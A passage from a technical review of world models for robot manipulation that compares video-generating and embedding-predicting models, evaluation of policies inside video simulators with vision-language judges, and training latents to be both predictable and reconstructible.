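The generative model in *Cosmos Policy* used the least robot data of any in the table. Its 185 demonstrations would total less than two hours if none ran longer than the time limits in its tests. That doesn't make it more sample-efficient than V-JEPA 2-AC, because V-JEPA 2-AC's tests differed more from its training data. The *Cosmos Policy* demonstrations came from the same robot and showed the same four tasks as the tests, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC had to work in new laboratories and could be given any photograph as a goal.

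Two experiments give some idea of what video pretraining contributes. In *Cosmos Policy*, starting from random weights instead of the video generator lowered the shirt-folding score from 99.5 to 80.8. The robot's movements also became so jerky that the researchers stopped testing for fear of damaging it. Ye and colleagues trained other policies, pretrained on images and text but not on robot data, on the same 500 hours of data as DreamZero. These policies made almost no progress on any group of tasks. They differ from DreamZero in more than their pretraining, but the 500 hours were evidently not enough on their own.

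A model that has learned from plenty of video and one robot may need very little data from another. Some of the most striking claims of data efficiency on hardware come from DreamZero, which predicts reconstruction latents. It adapted from the AgiBot to a different two-armed robot, YAM, with 30 minutes of unstructured practice data. Separately, training on 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or of the YAM robot, with no action data, improved the AgiBot's progress on new tasks, a relative gain of more than 42%.

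Learning on a real robot does not always require pretraining on video. DayDreamer (2022) applied Dreamer directly to physical robots. Dreamer learns its latents through reconstruction, using its own experience as training data. Zholus and colleagues credit DayDreamer with learning locomotion and manipulation in the real world.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that some recent systems gain more from learning to predict than from using predictions when they act. This may well apply to DreamZero and to *Cosmos Policy* without planning, since neither compares possible futures. V-JEPA 2-AC does depend on comparing them, but it also gets much of its knowledge from an encoder trained on video. S-JEPA gets much of its knowledge from the same encoder, which it used in its trials on a real arm.

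To test the claim about data, researchers would have to pretrain an embedding model and a generative model on the same video, then train both on increasing amounts of the same robot recordings. The comparison between V-JEPA 2-AC and Cosmos comes closest. Both models were pretrained on video and then learned about actions from DROID, and the embedding model did better with a twentieth as much video. But the comparison used only one amount of robot data and 50 trials per model in one laboratory, and the planners differed in network size and in how many actions they tried.

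## Uses that need predicted images, and models that serve both

A planner can choose a robot's actions without producing images of the future, but several other uses of world models depend on such images.

One use that needs predicted images is testing a policy without a robot. Most robot policies take camera images as input, so the world model has to supply them. The test starts from a real photograph. The policy outputs some actions, the model generates the images that the cameras would record next, and the policy responds to those. Someone then watches the video to judge whether the robot completed the task. Because there is no scene to reset, a team can run far more trials than on a real robot. *ProWorld* (2026) points out that many policies need several camera views and the robot's joint positions, all of which the model then has to predict.

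Yang's *WorldGym* uses a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that takes images and text as input, to judge the outcome. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains policies by reinforcement learning inside such a video model. To test the trained policies there, it runs a vision-language model five times on each video and takes the majority answer, which reduces random errors but not a bias that all five answers share.

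Video models can also produce training data. *DreamGen* (2025) generates videos of a robot at work, infers the actions in them, and adds the results to a policy's training set. On RoboCasa, this improved the policy whether it started with 720, 2,400 or 7,200 ordinary demonstrations. Each doubling of the number of generated videos raised performance by about the same amount.

### What a decoder trained afterwards can do

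LeWorldModel's forecast is a list of 192 numbers. A policy that expects a camera image can't use it, and neither can a vision-language model or a person. A team could retrain the policy to take embeddings, but the team would then be testing a different policy.

Training a decoder on frozen embeddings is easy. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) does this for LeWorldModel in Two-Room, and the decoded images become more accurate during training. But the decoder can't restore details that the encoder dropped. This is a bigger problem for judging outcomes than for planning, because a sharp picture of a gripper at the wrong angle can make a failed grasp look like a success. Richer embeddings lose less detail, and Nilaksh and colleagues used V-JEPA 2.1's embeddings with a decoder to run an existing policy inside the generated video.

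A judge may not need images. *Semantic World Models* (2025) trains a vision-language model to answer questions about the future directly from the current image and a sequence of actions. A planner could use it to predict whether a block will end up in a bowl. An image-based policy still couldn't act inside such a model, because the model returns an answer rather than the next image.

### Gemini policies in a Veo simulator

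*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports one of the most thorough tests of this idea. Veo 2 is a video generator that runs diffusion on reconstruction latents and decodes them into images. The team fine-tuned it on robot recordings to generate video from the current image and a series of future robot poses. The robot, ALOHA 2, has two arms and four cameras (one above, one at the side and one on each wrist). The model generates all four views as tiles of a single picture, which helps keep them consistent.

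The team compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions had typos or were in another language. Each generated episode lasted eight seconds, and people scored it as a success or a failure. The team then ran the same combinations on real robots. The study has more than 1,600 real trials, including the later tests.

One of its two measures of agreement is the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If policy $i$ has a real success rate of $R_i$ and there are $n$ policies,

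$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j|\;\mathbb{1}[\text{the simulator puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}].$$

Suppose two policies actually succeed 60% and 40% of the time. If the simulator predicts 40% and 60%, the MMRV is 0.2. If it predicts 30% and 10%, the MMRV is zero, although both predictions are 30 points too low. The other measure, the Pearson correlation, is also unaffected by a constant error. Both measures therefore assess whether a simulator can compare policies, not whether its success rates are right.

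Veo predicted success rates that were too low, but the simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its rates correlated strongly with the real ones.

The team then tested conditions unlike the training data. An image editor changed the overhead photograph, for instance by adding a soft toy or a coloured cloth, and a second version of Veo filled in the other three views. The simulator predicted that extra toys would hurt the strongest policy least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. The team checked this by rebuilding the edited scenes with real props. The predicted order was nearly right, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86, though these figures cover one policy in only a few conditions. The team also compared five policies on unfamiliar objects, but all of them did so badly that they were hard to tell apart.

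Watching the videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it often reached for a more familiar banana instead. Neither a success rate nor a distance between embeddings would reveal this.

Edited scenes also let the team look for dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. In one scene, the generated robot was told to quickly grab a red block near a person's hand, and it touched the hand. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The team saw the same behaviour when it staged these scenes with props. These tests confirm that these dangers were real, but they don't show how many others the simulator missed.

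The generated videos also contained errors. In one, a new object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. The team reports that contact, especially with small objects, is still hard to simulate.

### Hallucinations and unreliable judges

Other video models have the opposite bias from Veo's and make policies look too good. In *DreamTrue* (2026), people scored videos that several models generated from the actions of four policies on simulated two-armed tasks. The baseline models often showed a failed grasp succeeding. The success rates scored from their videos followed the line $y = 0.919x + 0.087$, where $x$ is the true success rate. A policy with a true success rate of 10% would score about 18%, and one with a rate of 80% would score about 82%, so the error is largest for poor policies. Further training cut the average error from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1.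 *ProWorld* addresses the same problem by adding failed attempts to its training data, since a model trained mostly on successful demonstrations has few examples of failure to learn from.

Later systems are faster and need fewer people. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a video model that generates each frame in four denoising steps. They tested eight policies from RoboArena, a benchmark that compares policies on real robots at several institutions. GPT-4o scored 4,186 generated 30-second videos, and the scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard. The test took 100 hours on an H100, or about 86 seconds per video.

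If an object vanishes from a generated video, a judge limited to yes or no will count that as the policy's failure. Jeon and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o score progress from 0 to 5, so a policy keeps the points it earned before the video went wrong. They told GPT-4o to look for the video model's errors only in the wrist camera's view, where most of them appear.

GPT-4o isn't an especially reliable judge. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts, most by real robots. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, and GPT-4o scored 0.69. Judges did well when success depended on which object had moved, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success depends on contact. When the evidence was unclear, they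 tended to answer "success", and longer reasoning didn't help.

An unreliable judge can still rank policies correctly. Suppose it recognizes a fraction $p$ of successes and a fraction $q$ of failures. A policy with a true success rate of $s$ then scores

$$p\,s + (1-q)(1-s) = (1-q) + (p+q-1)\,s.$$

Balanced accuracy is $(p+q)/2$, so when it is 0.69, the factor in front of $s$ is 0.38. A real gap of ten points between two policies shrinks to about four, which is still detectable with thousands of videos. This comparison assumes that $p$ and $q$ are the same for every policy. If one policy usually fails by narrowly missing its grasp, the judge will mistake more of its failures for successes and rank it too high.

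High correlations also depend on what the researchers compare. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), six policies' predicted success rates correlated at 0.983 with their real ones. But the world model received each policy's actions in advance, so the policies never had to respond to a generated image. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, adds that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the model. Reinforcement learning inside a video model increases this risk because it rewards any behaviour that the judge accepts.

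### Majumdar's forecast

In *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, Anirudha Majumdar (2026), who worked on the Veo study, expects video models to lead for another two to three years. He would bet on JEPAs becoming a critical part of robot world models over about five years.

His case for video rests partly on the uses above. Video models can supply a policy's input, start from edited photographs, and generate several futures for a vision-language model to filter. Their training task is also unambiguous, whereas an encoder trained to make its output predictable can collapse. But he considers the commercial argument strongest, that film and social media companies will pay for better video generators whether or not robots need them, just as the games industry funded depth cameras and the phone industry funded motion sensors.

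Majumdar bases his case for embeddings on longer tasks, which will matter more once robots have mastered basic manipulation. He thinks predicting every pixel may be feasible for 10 or 20 seconds, but is extremely hard and unnecessary for minutes or hours. He considers it an open question whether the features that are easy to predict are also the useful ones, but he takes the success of DINO's features in computer vision as a sign that they can be.

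Majumdar lists clear image metrics as an advantage of video models, but good scores on those metrics have often failed to predict success at control. Planners that use DINO features have produced strong results, which supports his hopes for embeddings. His claim about long tasks has less support, because LeWorldModel does poorly on distant goals. The commercial argument doesn't depend on any of these experiments.

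Majumdar doesn't expect embeddings to replace video models entirely, because the two can work together. *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* (Ziakas, Bar and Russo, 2026) combines them. A video model first generates frames leading from the current image to the goal. DINO-WM's encoder turns these frames into embeddings, and an optimizer then adjusts the embeddings and the actions together. The optimizer keeps the embeddings close to those of the video while requiring each one to match what DINO-WM predicts from the previous embedding and action. This corrects impossible events, such as an object jumping across the table.

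On Wall, with goals 50 steps away, this method succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 74% for DINO-WM with an ordinary search. On Push-T, with goals 25 steps away, it succeeded in 80% of trials against 74%, a difference that could be due to chance, and both methods reached only 6% at 80 steps. The 90% and 80% results required fine-tuning the video generator on 100 demonstrations of the task. Without fine-tuning, success on Push-T fell to 56%, below DINO-WM's 74%, so planning with a poor video can be less successful than planning without one.

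### Making a video model's latents predictable

Majumdar also suggests training one model with both kinds of loss. Scardecchia and Yang did this for robot video, after finding in a toy environment that a latent could be both predictable and nearly complete.

They began with the autoencoder from FLUX.1, an image generator, which compresses a 256-by-256 image into 16,384 numbers. They fine-tuned it on pairs of consecutive frames from BridgeV2 with the loss

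$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{temp}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{temp}} = \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert P(z_t,a_t) - z_{t+1}\rVert_1,$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the latent. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ compares the decoded image with the real one. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{temp}}$ rewards latents from which a small predictor can forecast the next latent, as in a JEPA. The reconstruction loss prevents complete collapse. After fine-tuning, Scardecchia and Yang froze the autoencoder, discarded the small predictor, and trained a diffusion world model on the latents.

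The first comparison used several autoencoders fine-tuned to the same reconstruction error, so their latents differed mainly in how they arranged the information. Adding latent prediction lowered the world model's pixel error by 3% on familiar scenes, 14% on videos from other robot setups, and 22.5% when the model used only two denoising steps. Using the current latent to predict the next image, rather than the next latent, barely helped. Latent prediction also made training longer, because the autoencoder needed about 35 times as many updates to reach the target reconstruction error.

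The two losses conflict because a decoder needs details that are hard to predict. Scardecchia and Yang reduced the conflict by giving the decoder a past frame as well:

$$\hat x_{t+1} = D(z_{t+1},\, x_t).$$

The decoder can copy the table and the wall from the past frame, so the latent only has to describe what has changed. During a rollout, the past frame is always the real image the rollout started from. Giving the decoder the past frame lowered the reconstruction error by 17 to 25% at every weight $\lambda$ tested. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the images were as accurate as those from an ordinary autoencoder trained only to reconstruct, and the share of the latents' variance that a linear predictor couldn't forecast was about half as large.

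### Results on robot video

In the main comparison, every autoencoder was trained for 80,000 updates and every world model for 100,000. Scardecchia and Yang tried inverse dynamics (inferring the action) as well as latent prediction, with $\lambda = 0.7$ for both. The pixel errors in the table are mean squared errors multiplied by 1,000, and "long rollouts" means frames 51 to 59. The last two columns give the correlation with real policy evaluations.

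| Autoencoder | Familiar scenes | Other robot setups | Long rollouts | Policy evaluation, 10 steps | Policy evaluation, 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 14.3 | 36.2 | 47.9 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Reconstruction, with past frame | 14.0 | 31.5 | 44.6 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Inverse dynamics, with past frame | 13.1 | 27.9 | 39.4 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Latent prediction, with past frame | 14.3 | 27.5 | 39.1 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

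On other robot setups and long rollouts, the two methods together lowered pixel error and LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity, by 15 to 24%. The past frame alone accounted for more than half of the drop in pixel error on other setups, but less than half on long rollouts. On familiar scenes, latent prediction didn't lower pixel error.

The world models also trained faster. They reached the baseline's final LPIPS 7.6 times sooner with latent prediction and 8.8 times sooner with inverse dynamics. For pixel error, the factors were 1.2 and 1.8. These figures exclude fine-tuning the autoencoder, which took about 42 hours on an H200 GPU, compared with 31 for the baseline. Training the baseline's world model took another 17 hours, so matching its LPIPS takes about 44 hours in total instead of 48. FLUX.1's autoencoder did almost as well as the baseline without any fine-tuning, so a team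 that needs only one world model might skip fine-tuning. The saving is larger for a team that trains many world models on the same latents.

At planning or testing time, both combined methods had a lower LPIPS with two denoising steps than the baseline had with ten, so they needed a fifth as many passes.

To test policy evaluation, Scardecchia and Yang ran three policies (OpenVLA, Octo and RT-1-X) on 17 tasks inside each world model, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged the videos. On 48 real recordings, it had recognized all 24 successes but only 18 of the 24 failures, so a policy that always failed could still get a success rate of about 25%. With ten denoising steps, the advantage of latent prediction over the baseline could be due to chance ($p = 0.08$), but with two steps it was very large. At two steps, the models trained only to reconstruct ranked Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real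 order, while both combined methods kept the right order.

These correlations are far below RoboWorld's 0.989 partly because they compare success on individual tasks, whereas a leaderboard averages over many tasks. They also come from one training run per model. Doubling the world model's training gave a similar pattern.

### Predictable and complete latents

These results suggest that a designer need not choose between latents that are easy to predict and latents from which a decoder can redraw the scene, although the two goals still compete. At $\lambda = 0.7$, the setting used for the main results, the reconstruction error was 28% higher than for the ordinary autoencoder. This did little harm because most of the error in a rollout comes from the forecast. Encoding and decoding a real frame produced only a few percent of the world models' pixel error.

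The latent also doesn't hold all the detail needed to reconstruct an image. When Scardecchia and Yang removed the past frame at $\lambda = 0.7$, the reconstruction error rose fivefold. The missing details come from the image that started the rollout, which works well as long as the scene stays largely the same. On a car or a walking robot, that image would soon be out of date. Scardecchia and Yang leave navigation and first-person video to future work.

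The benefits may shrink as models grow. With a much larger world model, latent prediction still helped on other robot setups and with two denoising steps, but it helped less on long rollouts and made forecasts of familiar scenes worse. Nilaksh and colleagues similarly found that embeddings lost their advantage in task success with a larger diffusion network. When Scardecchia and Yang started from DINOv2 instead of an autoencoder made for images, a small amount of latent prediction ($\lambda = 0.1$) still improved every measure, but larger amounts made most of them worse.

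None of these experiments searched for actions, in simulation or on a robot. Latents trained with latent prediction vary in fewer directions and follow straighter paths over time, which might make the distance between them a better planning cost, but Scardecchia and Yang didn't test this. They also didn't train an embedding model such as LeWorldModel on the same videos. Their world model processes 256 tokens per frame and needs at least two passes for each prediction, while LeWorldModel processes one token and needs one pass. A search as wide as LeWorldModel's would take 90,000 passes per plan, even without decoding any images.
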